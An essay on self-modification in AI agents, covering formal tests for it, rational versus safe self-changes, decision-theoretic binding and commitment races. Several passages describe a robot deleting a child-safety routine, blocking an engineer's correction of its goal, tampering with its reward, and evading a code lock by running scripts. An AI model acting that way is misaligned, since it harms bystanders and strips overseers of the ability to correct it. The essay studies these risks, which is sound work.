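# Self-modification in AI agents: telling safe changes from unsafe ones

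## What counts as self-modification

An artificial agent modifies itself when something it does changes how it will decide later. The standard case is a program that rewrites its own source code. This matters to engineers because what they have checked in the current program may not hold in the program that replaces it. The ability would also be hard to remove. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) points out that any agent that is part of the world it acts on, and has versatile enough actuators (such as arms and fingers), could in principle access its own code.

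In an online forum discussion under a post about what superintelligent machines would want, one commenter argued that any AI that can modify itself should have a hard barrier around code it cannot change, and that going without self-modifying AI for a century or so would be a sensible precaution. Another asked what the term "self-modification" covers. Someone who makes a promise or learns a fact presumably acts differently afterwards than they would have otherwise. If both count, a ban on self-modification would forbid learning, while a general permission would allow a machine to delete its own safeguards. The second commenter asked for a classification that would separate safe forms from unsafe ones or, "what may amount to the same thing", for criteria for when each class of self-modification is rational.

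One reply limited "self-modification" to structural changes, meaning changes to oneself other than changes to beliefs or memories, and excluded moving one's limbs and day-to-day metabolism. Another suggested that a whitelist of safe kinds of self-modification, drawn up in advance, might help in some circumstances. Another proposal would let an AI alter the internal values it needs for learning but forbid it to alter its own rules for reward, by analogy with people who take drugs that act on the brain's reward circuitry and can no longer manage their lives.

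All of these depend on words like "structural" and "reward", and they are hard to judge without a more exact description of what an agent consists of.

### A robot in the kitchen

Take a robot that cooks and washes up for a family. It is an agent, a system that chooses actions in the light of what it has observed. In the model that Everitt and colleagues use, the agent picks an action from a finite set A, receives a percept (a camera frame, a spoken request) from a finite set E, and repeats. The record of all actions and percepts so far is its history. The agent's policy, π, is a function from histories to actions:

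π : (A × E)* → A

The star means "any finite sequence of", so the policy gives an action for every possible history, including those that never occur. With ten actions and ten percepts, there are 10⁴⁰ possible histories of twenty steps. That is too many to store in a table, so the robot runs a fairly short program that computes the action it needs.

The agent also has a belief, which gives the probability of each possible next percept for every history and next action. For example, it might give the probability that a cup will crack if the agent puts it on the bottom rack of the dishwasher. The agent's utility function, u, represents its goal by giving each history a score between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximise the sum of its scores over time, with the score at step t multiplied by γᵗ⁻¹. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a low γ makes the agent favour the near future.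 Reinforcement learning is the special case in which the utility at each step is the reward the agent has just received. A rule for reward, as the forum exchange calls it, is therefore a kind of utility function.

### Three tests

With these parts in hand one can ask of any act whether it was self-modification, and there are at least three ways to answer:

- **The behaviour test.** The agent's later behaviour differs from what it would otherwise have been.
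- **The policy test.** A different policy is now in charge of the agent.
- **The machinery test.** The agent's code, weights, architecture or decision rule has changed, whatever happens to its behaviour.

Suppose the robot promises dinner at seven. It learns that the bottom rack cracks cups. It changes its goal from keeping the family fed to keeping the kitchen clean. It replaces its route planner with a faster one that returns the same routes. It also saves a note that the younger child cannot eat nuts.

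| The robot's act | Behaviour test | Policy test | Machinery test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Yes | No | No |
| Learned fact | Yes | No, if the policy takes in the whole history | No if the fact goes into a database, yes if it goes into the weights |
| New goal | Yes | Yes, unless both goals favour the same actions everywhere | Yes |
| Faster subroutine | Only in timing | No | Yes |
| Saved note | Yes, once the robot uses it | No if the note is part of the record, yes if it is part of the rule | No |

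Almost any act with consequences that the agent later notices passes the behaviour test. Wiping the table passes, because the robot will later skip a table it sees is clean. A ban built on this test would allow the robot to do very little. Yet the faster route planner barely counts as self-modification under the test, which is odd for an edit to the robot's own code.

The word "otherwise" is also a problem. An engineer can run two copies of the robot, with and without the promise, and compare them, but the robot has to make the comparison by reasoning about its own choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, gives a simple example of how this can fail. An agent that is certain which action it will take assigns every other action a probability of zero. The usual way to compute another action's expected utility is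 to condition on that action, which here means dividing by zero.

The policy test is much stricter. Everitt and colleagues build it into their model by giving every action two components, something the agent does in the world and the name of the policy that will choose its next action. An agent that always names its present policy is non-modifying. The natural names are computer programs, with an interpreter that turns each program into the policy it computes. (Some policies must go without a name, because there are always more functions from histories to actions than there are actions, and here the actions include the names.)

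By this test, an ordinary learning algorithm does not modify itself. Everitt and colleagues mention two such algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA. Q-learning estimates how good each action is in each situation, revises an estimate after each reward, and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose the robot's estimates for a cup are 0.6 for the bottom rack and 0.5 for the top. It uses the bottom rack, the cup cracks, and the reward is 0. With a learning rate of one half, and ignoring any later rewards, the new estimate for the bottom rack is 0.6 + 0.5 × (0 − 0.6) = 0.3, so the next cup goes on the top rack. The robot's behavior has changed, but the rule for revising estimates and picking the highest was there from the start. Anyone who knew that rule and the history could have worked out where the second cup would go. The same policy covers both the history in which the cup cracked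 and the one in which it survived.

Keeping the promise doesn't require self-modification either. The robot's policy already specified what to do in histories where it has said "seven o'clock". If the policy specifies starting to cook at six in those histories, the robot keeps its word without replacing any part of its policy.

Accidents can count as self-modification. Everitt and colleagues' examples include a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a computer terminal to patch its code, and a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. The rover follows a different policy after the collision, even though it didn't decide to change itself.

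Everitt and colleagues have a second version of the model in which the agent picks its next utility function instead of its next policy, and they show that the two powers are nearly equivalent. For any policy π, one can define a utility function that gives 1 whenever the latest action is the one π would have chosen and 0 otherwise. Following π is then optimal, so an agent can bring about any change of policy by changing its goal. Conversely, an agent that is free to choose its next policy can choose the one that best serves some other goal. The proposal to forbid only edits to the rules for reward therefore has a loophole, because a robot with read-only reward code could still write itself a policy that is optimal for a different reward.

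The machinery test is the closest to the forum's "structural changes". In the model, two programs can compute the same policy. When the robot installs the faster route planner, its program changes but its function from histories to actions does not, so the installation counts as self-modification under the machinery test but not under the policy test. Everitt and colleagues are a little loose here, since they list speed-ups that leave behaviour "essentially identical" among beneficial self-modifications. If the behaviour were exactly identical, the policy would not have changed under their formal definition.

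The weakness of the machinery test is that its result depends on where the robot stores a belief. If the robot writes the fact about the nuts into a database, only its beliefs change. If it retrains its neural network on the same fact, it changes the weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. That counts as a structural change under the test, even though the child gets the same dinner in both cases.

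The forum post *Is there a recursive self improvement hierarchy* counts agent X as having modified itself into agent Y only if Y has the same hardware resources that X had. This distinguishes self-modification from emulation, in which X stays as it is and works through Y's program step by step, as a person with enough paper could work through any program by hand. The post also suggests a measure, the emulation penalty, which is the time a program takes under the agent's fastest possible emulation divided by the time it takes when it runs directly on the machine. The penalty is enormous for the person working on paper, but it might be small for a robot with locked core code and permission to run scripts. If so, the lock provides little protection, because the robot can run as a script the same program that the lock prevents it from becoming. Processors have privilege levels that make some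 code harder to alter than the rest, so a hard barrier around the core code is feasible, but it wouldn't stop the robot from acting on a new rule.

### Where the agent ends

The policy test's clear answer about learning depends on what one counts as part of the agent. Everitt and colleagues give the policy the entire history as input, and the policy computes the table of estimates from it. It is also correct to call the current table the robot's policy, because it maps the state of the kitchen to an action. On that description, the robot got a new policy as soon as the cup cracked.

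The saved note is even harder to classify. In the formal model the agent never forgets, so a note about something already in its history adds nothing. A real robot has limited memory. If its designers treat the notes file as part of what the robot has observed, the robot reads the line about nuts and applies its old policy to it. If they treat the file as standing instructions for how to respond to the day's observations, the robot writes itself a new policy when it adds a note.

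Even a robot that rewrites itself completely can be described as following one fixed policy, as long as its programs are deterministic. Suppose the robot starts with program A, which installs program B after any power cut. Together they follow a single rule, which is to do what A does until there is a power cut and what B does from then on. That rule is a function from histories to actions in the world, and it never changes. The same is true of any chain of rewrites, because the starting program and the history determine which program is in charge at each step. The test can therefore identify self-modification only once somebody has specified which component holds the current policy. The model's definition does this by making the next policy a separate part of the action, but in a real robot an engineer has to choose the component.

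*Embedded Agency* explains why nothing forces us to draw the boundary between an agent and its environment in one particular place. The survey contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game through a controller and can treat himself as an unchanging atom, with Emmy, who is inside the environment she is trying to optimise and is made of the same sort of pieces as everything else there. Unlike Alexei, Emmy has no obvious boundary and has to draw one. If a second robot runs the same code as she does, where she draws it determines whether she thinks she controls one robot or both. Tools raise the same question. Suppose a forecaster rewires the computer she uses to predict the weather. If she and the computer together make up the predictor, the predictor has edited its own low-level workings, but if the computer is only her tool, she has changed something outside herself.

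*Embedded Agency* uses the heading "robust delegation" for an agent that learns over time, an agent that makes a large improvement to itself, and an agent that builds a powerful tool. In each case, something has to ensure that a successor, possibly a much more capable one, keeps serving the goals of the agent that produced it. A kitchen robot that is forbidden to change its own code, but allowed to build a second robot and put it in charge of the kitchen, still has this problem.

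### Rational and safe

Whether a self-modification is safe is a different question from whether it is rational. A change is rational for an agent if, given its present beliefs and utility function, the agent expects more utility with the change than without it. Using the present utility function, rather than the one the agent is about to adopt, is a substantial assumption, and theorems on goal change depend on it. A change is safe for others if it does not harm the people it affects. Rationality does not guarantee this, because the agent's utility function may not take those people into account at all.

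A self-modification can be rational but unsafe, or the reverse. Suppose a cleaning robot's utility depends only on how clean the floor is, and it has a routine that makes it stop whenever a toddler crawls past. Deleting the routine would give the robot more time to clean and so raise its expected utility, which makes the deletion rational, but it is plainly unsafe. If the robot instead replaced its goal with standing in a cupboard, nobody would get hurt, but the change would be irrational because the robot would stop cleaning the floor.

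Writers on the subject often consider only whether a change is bad for the agent, or only whether it is bad for others. Suber, in *The Ethics of Deep Self-Modification*, expects machines to become precise enough at editing themselves that some deep enhancements are worth the risk of "self-mutilation", and thinks at least some machines are likely to agree. That is a judgement about rationality, since the machine weighs the danger to itself and not the danger to bystanders. The drug analogy in the forum exchange mixes the two kinds of harm. The addict's life falls apart, which is bad by the addict's own standards, and the addict turns to crime, which is bad for everybody else.

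The machine counterpart of that analogy is called wireheading, after the direct electrical stimulation of the brain's reward centre. Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* concludes that wireheading remains an unsolved problem for rational self-improving machines above a certain capacity, although many think such machines would choose not to do it. Even if they are right that a rational machine would leave its reward rule alone, the machine would be no safer than that rule.

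Another participant in the forum exchange asked how anyone would stop an AI from editing its reward, and whether the idea was to add a negative term to its reward function. Everitt and colleagues consider this sort of penalty and call it an easy way to prevent dangerous self-modifications. But they note that it would also penalize useful ones, such as the faster route planner, and that a utility function that allows only the useful ones may be hard to write. To write one, a designer would already need a way to tell useful modifications from dangerous ones.

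An agent can also endanger people by refusing a change. If the robot's goal contains a mistake, an engineer will want to correct it, but the correction would make the robot less likely to achieve the mistaken goal. The robot therefore acts rationally when it declines this self-modification and blocks the engineer's access to its code. *Embedded Agency* lists corrigibility as an open problem, meaning how to get an agent to allow modifications, or even help with them, when its goals give it a reason not to.

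## Making a promise: when it is rational to bind oneself

The kitchen robot's policy already included keeping its promise of dinner at seven. Suppose instead that an agent's policy is never to do anything it expects to make it worse off. That agent will keep a promise only when it doesn't expect to lose by doing so, and anyone who knows this will trust it only in those cases. The agent may do better to bind itself, which means acting now so that its later self will, or must, follow a chosen course.

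### The hitchhiker in the desert

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives the standard example. A man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver around, a stranger, and offers a large reward for a lift home. He can't pay until they arrive, so he has to promise. But his blushes or tone of voice always give him away when he lies, and he knows he never does what will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him. So he knows he would not pay, the driver can tell, and the man spends the night in the desert.

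Parfit attaches no numbers to the story. The version that circulates among AI researchers, which the wiki entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker* quotes, raises the stakes to death by thirst and makes the driver an expert reader of faces. Even an expert is sometimes wrong, so one can ask how good the driver has to be. Say that rescue is worth 1,000,000 to the hitchhiker, that the promised payment costs him 1,000, and that the driver predicts correctly with probability p and gives lifts only to people he expects to pay. A hitchhiker who pays gets a lift when the driver is right, and one who doesn't pay gets a lift when the driver is wrong. Their expected utilities are:

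- pays: p × 999,000
- does not pay: (1 − p) × 1,000,000

Being a payer has the higher expected value when p, the probability that the driver predicts correctly, exceeds 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 0.5003. With p = 0.9, the expected value is 899,100 for a payer and 100,000 for a non-payer. The driver only has to do slightly better than chance because the rescue is worth a thousand times the payment. If he asked for 900,000, he would have to be right about 91% of the time for being a payer to be better.

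Once the hitchhiker is safe in town, he ends up with 999,000 if he pays and 1,000,000 if he refuses, so paying only makes him worse off. The value of p no longer matters because the driver has already made his prediction and acted on it.

Parfit argues that the hitchhiker cannot simply decide, out in the desert, to keep his promise, even though making that decision would be better for him. Nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do, so the man could sincerely decide to pay only if he already believed that he sometimes acts against his own interests. Something about him or his situation therefore has to change before his promise is credible, and philosophers disagree about what.

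### Incentives, intentions and rules

Thomas Schelling's answer in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) is to change the incentives. Schelling observed that being liable to a lawsuit is valuable because it lets one make promises that others will believe. Suppose the hitchhiker could sign a contract in the desert that fines him 1,500 for defaulting. Once in town, he would lose 1,000 by paying and 1,500 by refusing, so he would pay. His goal and his policy would be unchanged, so by the policy test he has not modified himself. But this requires a court that will enforce the contract, and it often costs money.

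Another possibility is that a promise changes the speaker's intentions. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983, separates intending to do something from doing it. An eccentric billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scan will check for the intention at midnight. If you have it, the money will be in your account in the morning, hours before the time for drinking, and you don't have to drink the toxin to get it. You may not hire a hypnotist or make a side bet that would give you a reason to drink.

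By the afternoon you will either have the million or not, and drinking won't affect that. If you can see at midnight that you will have no reason to drink, it is hard to see how you could intend to. Kavka concluded that we cannot form an intention just because having it would benefit us, since our reasons for the act itself limit what we can intend. Michael Bratman, who treats intentions as parts of plans, agrees that one cannot rationally form an intention that one expects to have no reason to carry out. On his view, plans have some stability, and a sensible planner doesn't keep reopening every question. But that stability doesn't give the planner a reason to drink the toxin after foreseeing the whole situation and finding no reason to drink.

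The hitchhiker is in the same position, provided that he cares only about his own interests. Most people would say that a promise to someone who has just saved your life is itself a reason to pay, and anyone moved by that reason can easily intend to pay, but Parfit's hitchhiker is not moved by it. Without Kavka's rule against hypnotists, though, an agent that can edit its own code doesn't have to reason its way to an intention. It can write the instruction to pay into its program and let the driver read it.

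David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) recommends changing the rule by which one chooses. A straightforward maximiser always picks the act with the highest expected utility at the time. A constrained maximiser keeps mutually beneficial agreements with people she expects to do the same, even when breaking them has higher expected utility. Her disposition can benefit her if others can guess it rather better than chance, even if people aren't transparent, because others will then let her into agreements from which they exclude the straightforward maximiser. The inequality for p above is a small instance of this argument. Gauthier then argues that if it is rational to have the disposition, it is rational to act on it, so the hitchhiker in town ought to pay.

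Edward McClennen reaches a similar conclusion by asking what it costs to manage one's later self. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, recounts his example, a game in which Row moves first and Column second. The payoffs are in the order Row, Column:

| | Column plays No-U | Column plays U |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays No-D** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row plays D** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column does better with U whatever Row has done. Row foresees this and plays D, so they get 2 each, although Row could have had 4 and Column 3. Column is like the hitchhiker, and Row is like the driver who leaves him in the desert. If Column could buy a device that made U impossible, Row would play No-D, and Column would get 3 minus the price of the device, say 2.8. A *sophisticated* chooser, in McClennen's terms, expects her later self not to follow her plan and uses such devices, as Ulysses did when he had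 his crew tie him to the mast. A *resolute* chooser carries out her plan without the device, and so gets the full 3.

As Yudkowsky points out, resolve alone is not always enough. Ulysses only has to restrain himself, so firm resolve would have served him as well as the rope. But Column also has to convince Row, and the hitchhiker has to convince the driver, so their resolve is useful only if the other party can see it. If Column privately resolves to play No-U but Row is unconvinced and plays D, Column gets 1, the worst result in the table.

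Parfit agrees with Gauthier that the hitchhiker would be better off trustworthy, and that he should make himself trustworthy if he can. But Parfit denies that this makes it rational to pay. He argues from a case he calls Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens the safe. The man thinks the robber will probably kill them all even if he opens it, to get rid of the witnesses. So he takes a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. When the robber tortures him, he cries out that it is agony and begs the robber to go on. Threats are useless against someone in this state, and the robber can only flee.

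It was rational for the man to take the drug and to stay under its influence while the robber was in the house, but what he did under its influence was still crazy. Parfit infers that it can be rational to acquire a motive and irrational to lose it, even when the acts it causes are irrational. He calls this "rational irrationality". On the self-interest theory he is examining, the hitchhiker acts rationally when he makes himself someone who will pay, acts irrationally when he pays in town, and has no reason to regret doing both.

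Gauthier and Parfit would thus advise the man in the desert to make the same change, but they differ over how to describe what he does afterwards. If the driver is reliable, this disagreement has no effect on what the man ends up with. It matters a great deal when a commitment fails to work as intended, as threats sometimes do.

### Newcomb's problem and the self-modifying agent

Decision theorists have argued about a closely related puzzle, Newcomb's problem, since Robert Nozick published it in 1969. There are two boxes, and you may take both or only the second. The first contains a thousand dollars. The second contains a million if a very reliable predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take both. She has already made her prediction, so the contents can no longer change.

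An evidential decision theorist asks what each choice would indicate about the contents. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, taking one box has an expected value of 900,000, and taking both has an expected value of 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 101,000. He therefore takes one box. A causal decision theorist counts only what her choice would bring about. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory*, sets out the calculation, following David Lewis. The agent lists the possible causal situations K, each of which settles how outcomes depend on her acts. She works out the expected utility of an act in each situation, and averages these using her present degrees of belief, Cr:

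CU(act) = Σ_K Cr(K) × Σ_O Cr(O | act and K) × U(O)

Here O ranges over outcomes and U(O) is the utility of each. In Newcomb's problem there are two causal situations, "the second box is full" and "the second box is empty". If the second box is full, taking both boxes yields 1,001,000 rather than 1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both yields 1,000 rather than 0. Taking both boxes therefore yields 1,000 more, however likely the agent thinks it is that the second box is full. By the same reasoning, the hitchhiker should keep his money once he is in town.

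Suppose the causal decision theorist hears about the game before the predictor examines her. If she can now irrevocably resolve to take one box, her resolution will cause the predictor to put the million in. With the same 90% predictor, her expected payoff is 900,000 if she makes the resolution and 101,000 if she doesn't, so causal decision theory favours making it. Yudkowsky writes that all decision theories agree on this, and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls it uncontroversial. A causal agent that foresees such problems and can modify its own code will do so to bind itself.

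*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham, 2010) distinguishes an agent that has an extra option, which locks in a whole course of action, from an agent that has the willpower to follow through on whatever it plans. Willpower doesn't help a strict causal decision theorist, because she would have carried out any plan that agrees with the theory anyway, and if she carries out a plan that conflicts with it, she is no longer a strict causal decision theorist. She needs the extra option to bind herself, and the ability to rewrite one's own code is an option of this kind.

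The rewritten agent treats predictors differently depending on whether they examined it before or after the edit. Suppose that a causal agent edits itself on Monday. One predictor examined it on Sunday, another will examine it on Tuesday, and it will face both pairs of boxes on Wednesday. The edit can influence what Tuesday's predictor does, so the agent writes a successor that takes only the opaque box from Tuesday's pair. It also writes the successor to take both of Sunday's boxes, because the edit can't affect their contents and taking both will collect 1,000 more whatever they are. If Sunday's predictor was accurate, she foresaw the edit and left the opaque box empty.

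The successor thus honours only predictions made after the change. In Meacham's extreme version, the predictor makes her prediction before the agent is born. No act of binding can then affect the prediction, so a causal decision theorist with every power to bind herself still takes both boxes and ends up with a thousand dollars. A machine may actually face this situation, because anyone who studied its design before it first ran has already formed expectations about it, and it has no causal reason to live up to them.

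Yudkowsky's proposal, timeless decision theory, has no such cut-off date. A timeless agent treats its decision as the output of a computation and an accurate prediction as depending on that same output, so it takes one box whenever the prediction was made. Yudkowsky claims that a causal or evidential agent that can modify itself will choose to imitate a timeless one "on a large class of problems". That seems right, but Sunday's boxes fall outside the class, because a causal agent would turn itself into something that acts like a timeless agent only from Monday onwards.

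Evidential agents also have reasons to bind themselves. In a case Yudkowsky calls Newcomb's Soda, experimenters give each subject one of two sodas at random. The first causes an unconscious craving for chocolate ice cream, and everyone who drinks it later receives a million dollars. The second causes a craving for vanilla and comes with no payment. Subjects then choose an ice cream, and those who eat vanilla get an extra thousand dollars. Among past subjects, 90% of those who chose chocolate had drunk the first soda, and 90% of those who chose vanilla had drunk the second. After drinking, an evidential agent chooses chocolate because that choice is good evidence that it will receive the million (an expected $900,000, against $101,000 for vanilla). Before drinking, it would rather commit itself to vanilla. A choice made that early is no evidence about which soda it will get, so the expected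 payoff is $501,000 for vanilla and $500,000 for chocolate.

### From "I would become it" to "it is rational"

One could argue that if a causal decision theorist would turn herself into a one-boxer given the chance, then one-boxing must be the better rule even by her standards, and therefore the rational one.

Meacham makes the first half of this thought precise with an idea from Brian Skyrms. A decision rule is *self-recommending* for an agent if, when the agent uses it to rank whole strategies, the strategy that a follower of the rule would carry out is among the best. A rule can fail this test for reasons that don't count against it. For example, an agent who knows she will forget something important may prefer a strategy fixed in advance to her later judgement. Meacham sets such cases aside, along with agents who expect their goals to change or their discipline to slip. Even then, neither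 causal nor evidential decision theory is always self-recommending, which he takes to be some reason to look for another rule.

The causal decision theorist replies that the predictor is paying people to be irrational. Yudkowsky, who rejects this reply, illustrates it with a superintelligence that gives money to people who believe that the sky is green. Taking a pill to acquire that belief would be sensible, but the belief would still be false. Similarly, the causal theorist can agree that she ought to make herself a one-boxer before the prediction and still maintain that someone who faces the boxes without having bound herself ought to take both.

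Arntzenius adds two cases that suggest wealth is a poor guide to rationality. In the first, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor rewards people who take only one box even though they can see the money in the other. Causal and evidential decision theorists take both boxes, so they always find the million missing. People whom Arntzenius calls insane leave the smaller sum and get the million, but he doesn't think this makes them more rational.

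In the second case, following evidential decision theory loses money, though it usually earns more than following causal decision theory. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor announces whether the bettor will win or lose. An evidential bettor always bets on the Red Sox, because if she is told she will win, she would rather win $2 than $1, and if she is told she will lose, she would rather lose $1 than $2. She loses an average of 70 cents a game. A causal bettor ignores the announcements, bets on the Yankees and makes an average of 70 cents a game.

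Arntzenius, with Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, has also defended standard decision theory in a way that bears directly on self-modification. In one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the last, and offers them to Eve one at a time at ever shorter intervals. Each piece is worth its size to her, and the whole apple is worth 1. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden, a loss of 10. Taking any single piece makes her better off whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and finishes at −9. If she could have bound herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would have had nearly all of the apple and kept Eden. The three philosophers conclude that Eve's decision theory is sound and that she merely lacks a useful ability, the ability to bind herself.

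Under what Meacham calls the Binding Principle, the general form of this defence, a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He rejects the principle, and I think his main argument succeeds if one grants that Eve's result is bad. An Eve with a binding option faces a different decision problem, and doing well there does not help the Eve who has no such option. The principle also helps the causal theorist little. The evidential bettor can use it to excuse her losses, because she would have bound herself to the Yankees before the announcements began, but a causal decision theorist whose predictor acted before her birth has no such excuse.

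Nor is Eve's disaster inevitable without binding. Meacham constructs a rule, cohesive decision theory, on which an agent performs whatever act belongs to the best overall strategy as judged by her initial beliefs and utilities. In effect she does what she would have bound herself to do, without having had to bind herself. (Rules of this family have costs of their own, since they can tell an agent to pay up after she has learned that paying gains her nothing, as in the problem known as counterfactual mugging.)

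None of this justifies inferring "R is the rational rule" from "I would modify myself to follow rule R". Meacham thinks a cohesive theory is justified to the extent that it gives intuitively correct answers, so he doesn't rely on this inference. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz disputes a closely related premise, that we should measure the rationality of a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. Elsewhere, Schwarz observes that someone who binds herself to take one box turns her future self into an automaton. The later self carries out a plan without making a decision, so we can learn little from its one-boxing about what someone who still has to decide ought to do.

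But a self-modifying agent doesn't need the inference. It only has to compare the expected utility of running each program, and it can install the better one even if it regards that program's later acts as irrational. So an engineer who has built a causal decision theorist, and has checked how causal decision theorists behave, can't count on the agent remaining one after it learns that other agents are predicting it.

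### Threats and commitment races

Threats can bind an agent in much the same way as the promises discussed so far, but they are less benign. Parfit defines a threat as a declaration that I will do X unless you do Y, where my doing X would be worse for both of us. (If X would be worse only for you, he calls it a warning.) Among transparent people who never act against their own interests, a person benefits from becoming a *threat-fulfiller*, someone who always carries out their threats, however bad the result for themselves, because everyone else will believe the threats and give in.

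Suppose a threat-fulfiller demands 1,000, and carrying out the threat would cost him 50,000. If his victims give in 99% of the time, each threat has an expected value of 0.99 × 1,000 − 0.01 × 50,000 = 490, so modifying himself to carry out his threats was worthwhile. The hitchhiker's calculation has the same form, but he pays after getting what he wanted, while the threat-fulfiller pays only when he fails to get it.

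In a later article, "Assure and Threaten", Gauthier used this difference to separate the two. He proposed that carrying out a commitment is rational only if it leaves one better off than if one had never made the commitment. The hitchhiker who pays has 999,000 and would otherwise have been stuck in the desert, so he meets this condition. The man whose threat has failed is down 50,000 and would otherwise have been at zero, so he should not carry it out. This seems a sensible rule for people who can still reconsider. An agent that has rewritten its code so that it cannot reconsider will carry out the threat anyway, and the edit had an expected gain of 490 when the agent made it.

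The natural defence is to become someone who ignores threats, which is also a way of binding oneself. Parfit imagines two people on a desert island, one of whom has a bomb and has made himself a threat-fulfiller. He keeps the other as a slave by threatening to blow up the island. The slave frees himself by visibly becoming a threat-ignorer, and in the process comes to believe that ignoring threats is always rational. Then, in a moment of forgetfulness, the man with the bomb threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The former slave refuses, and they die. Parfit argues that it was rational for the former slave to acquire his belief but irrational for him to die for a coconut, so the benefit of believing an act rational does not make the act rational. Even if Parfit is right, the two men's precautions were each sensible but together led to both their deaths.

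Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, generalises the point to artificial agents that can modify themselves. He considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. Such agents are bullies, he says, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. Among them, the first to commit often has a large advantage. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses, so a driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window wins. If both do it at once, they crash. An agent counts as first if the other learns of its commitment while still free to adjust, regardless of which agent committed earlier in time.

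A change can be rational for each agent and bad for both. Suppose two agents have 10 units to divide. If neither binds itself, they take 5 each. If one binds itself to accept no less than 8, the other settles for 2. If both do so, they fight and get nothing. If each thinks the other has bound itself with probability q, binding is worth 8(1 − q) and waiting is worth 2q + 5(1 − q), so binding is better whenever q is below 0.6. Two agents that each put the chance at one half will therefore both bind and get nothing. Even if each estimates the chance correctly and the game settles at q = 0.6, they fight 36% of the time and average 3.2 units each, compared with 5 if they could not modify themselves. A rule that approved every self-change the agent expected to gain from would have allowed all of these commitments.

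The problem remains even when agents have good intentions. In Kokotajlo's example, two artificial general intelligences bind themselves only to resist bullying and punish it heavily, but they have slightly different ideas of what bullying is. Agent A judges fairness by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. Agent B uses the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the division with the largest product of the two parties' gains. The two solutions often agree, but suppose there are 10 units to divide and B can use at most 5. The Nash solution gives each agent 5, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 6.67 and B 3.33, because A could get up to twice as much as B. If A has bound itself to insist on 6.67 and B to insist on 5, their demands total 11.67. When they meet, years after making their commitments, each regards the other as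 the bully and they are locked into war.

Kokotajlo argues that agents clever enough to rewrite themselves may still commit too early, even if they foresee the danger. They gain as a group by thinking longer before they commit, but each gains individually by committing early, when it knows less. He thinks ruinous threats are rare in human society because people are bad at binding themselves. A machine, he says, can bind itself by altering its code and may find it easier to prove that it has done so. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks what would have happened if she had been able to commit to it. He holds these claims tentatively and does not say that disaster is likely.

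Whether the problem has a technical solution is unsettled. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argued that an agent could escape the pressure by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The remaining claim is that the proposed scheme would keep a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster. The overlap between A and B is 1.67 units out of 10, so the scheme would help them if that counts as small.

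## Learning a fact: when it is rational to change one's beliefs

An agent that learns more normally makes better choices, so hardly anybody wants to forbid learning. An exception is a commitment race, in which an agent can do better by acting before it knows much. An agent's beliefs can also change without it learning anything. The kitchen robot might come to believe that a cup is fragile because it has tested the cup, but a fault that overwrote a number in its memory could produce the same belief.

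### Conditionalization

The standard rule for revising beliefs on evidence is conditionalization. If an agent learns E and nothing else, its new probability for any claim H is its old probability for H given E:

P_new(H) = P_old(H | E) = P_old(H and E) / P_old(E)

The old probability of E has to be above zero, or the formula divides by zero.

Suppose 30% of the family's cups are fragile, and the robot taps each cup with a spoon before washing it. A fragile cup gives a dull note 80% of the time, and a sturdy cup does so 10% of the time. Out of 100 cups, 24 fragile ones and 7 sturdy ones sound dull. When the robot hears a dull note, its probability that the cup is fragile should rise from 0.3 to 24/31, or about 0.77. Of the 69 cups that give a clear note, 6 are fragile, so a clear note should lower the probability to about 0.09.

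Most statements of the rule assume that E is true. If the robot's microphone is unreliable, the robot has learned only that the microphone registered a dull note. It should conditionalize on that, and the probability will rise less.

### Better choices

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers expected utility. Suppose putting a cup in the dishwasher has a utility of 10 if the cup is sturdy and −20 if it is fragile, while washing it by hand has a utility of 4 either way. Without the tap, the dishwasher has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so the robot washes by hand and gets 4. With the tap, it still washes cups that sound dull by hand, but it puts those that sound clear in the dishwasher, for an average utility of 7.39. Its expected utility is now 0.31 × 4 + 0.69 × 7.39 = 6.34, which is 2.34 higher than without the tap. If washing by hand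 had a utility of 8, the robot would wash every cup by hand whatever it heard, and its expected utility would be 8 with or without the tap.

The proof compares two ways of choosing. Let E₁, E₂ and so on be the possible results of the test, and let a range over the available acts:

max_a Σ_i P(E_i) × EU(a | E_i) ≤ Σ_i P(E_i) × max_a EU(a | E_i)

On the left, the agent picks one act for all results, while on the right it picks the best act for each result. The right side cannot be smaller, because an agent that can choose an act for each result can also choose the same act every time.

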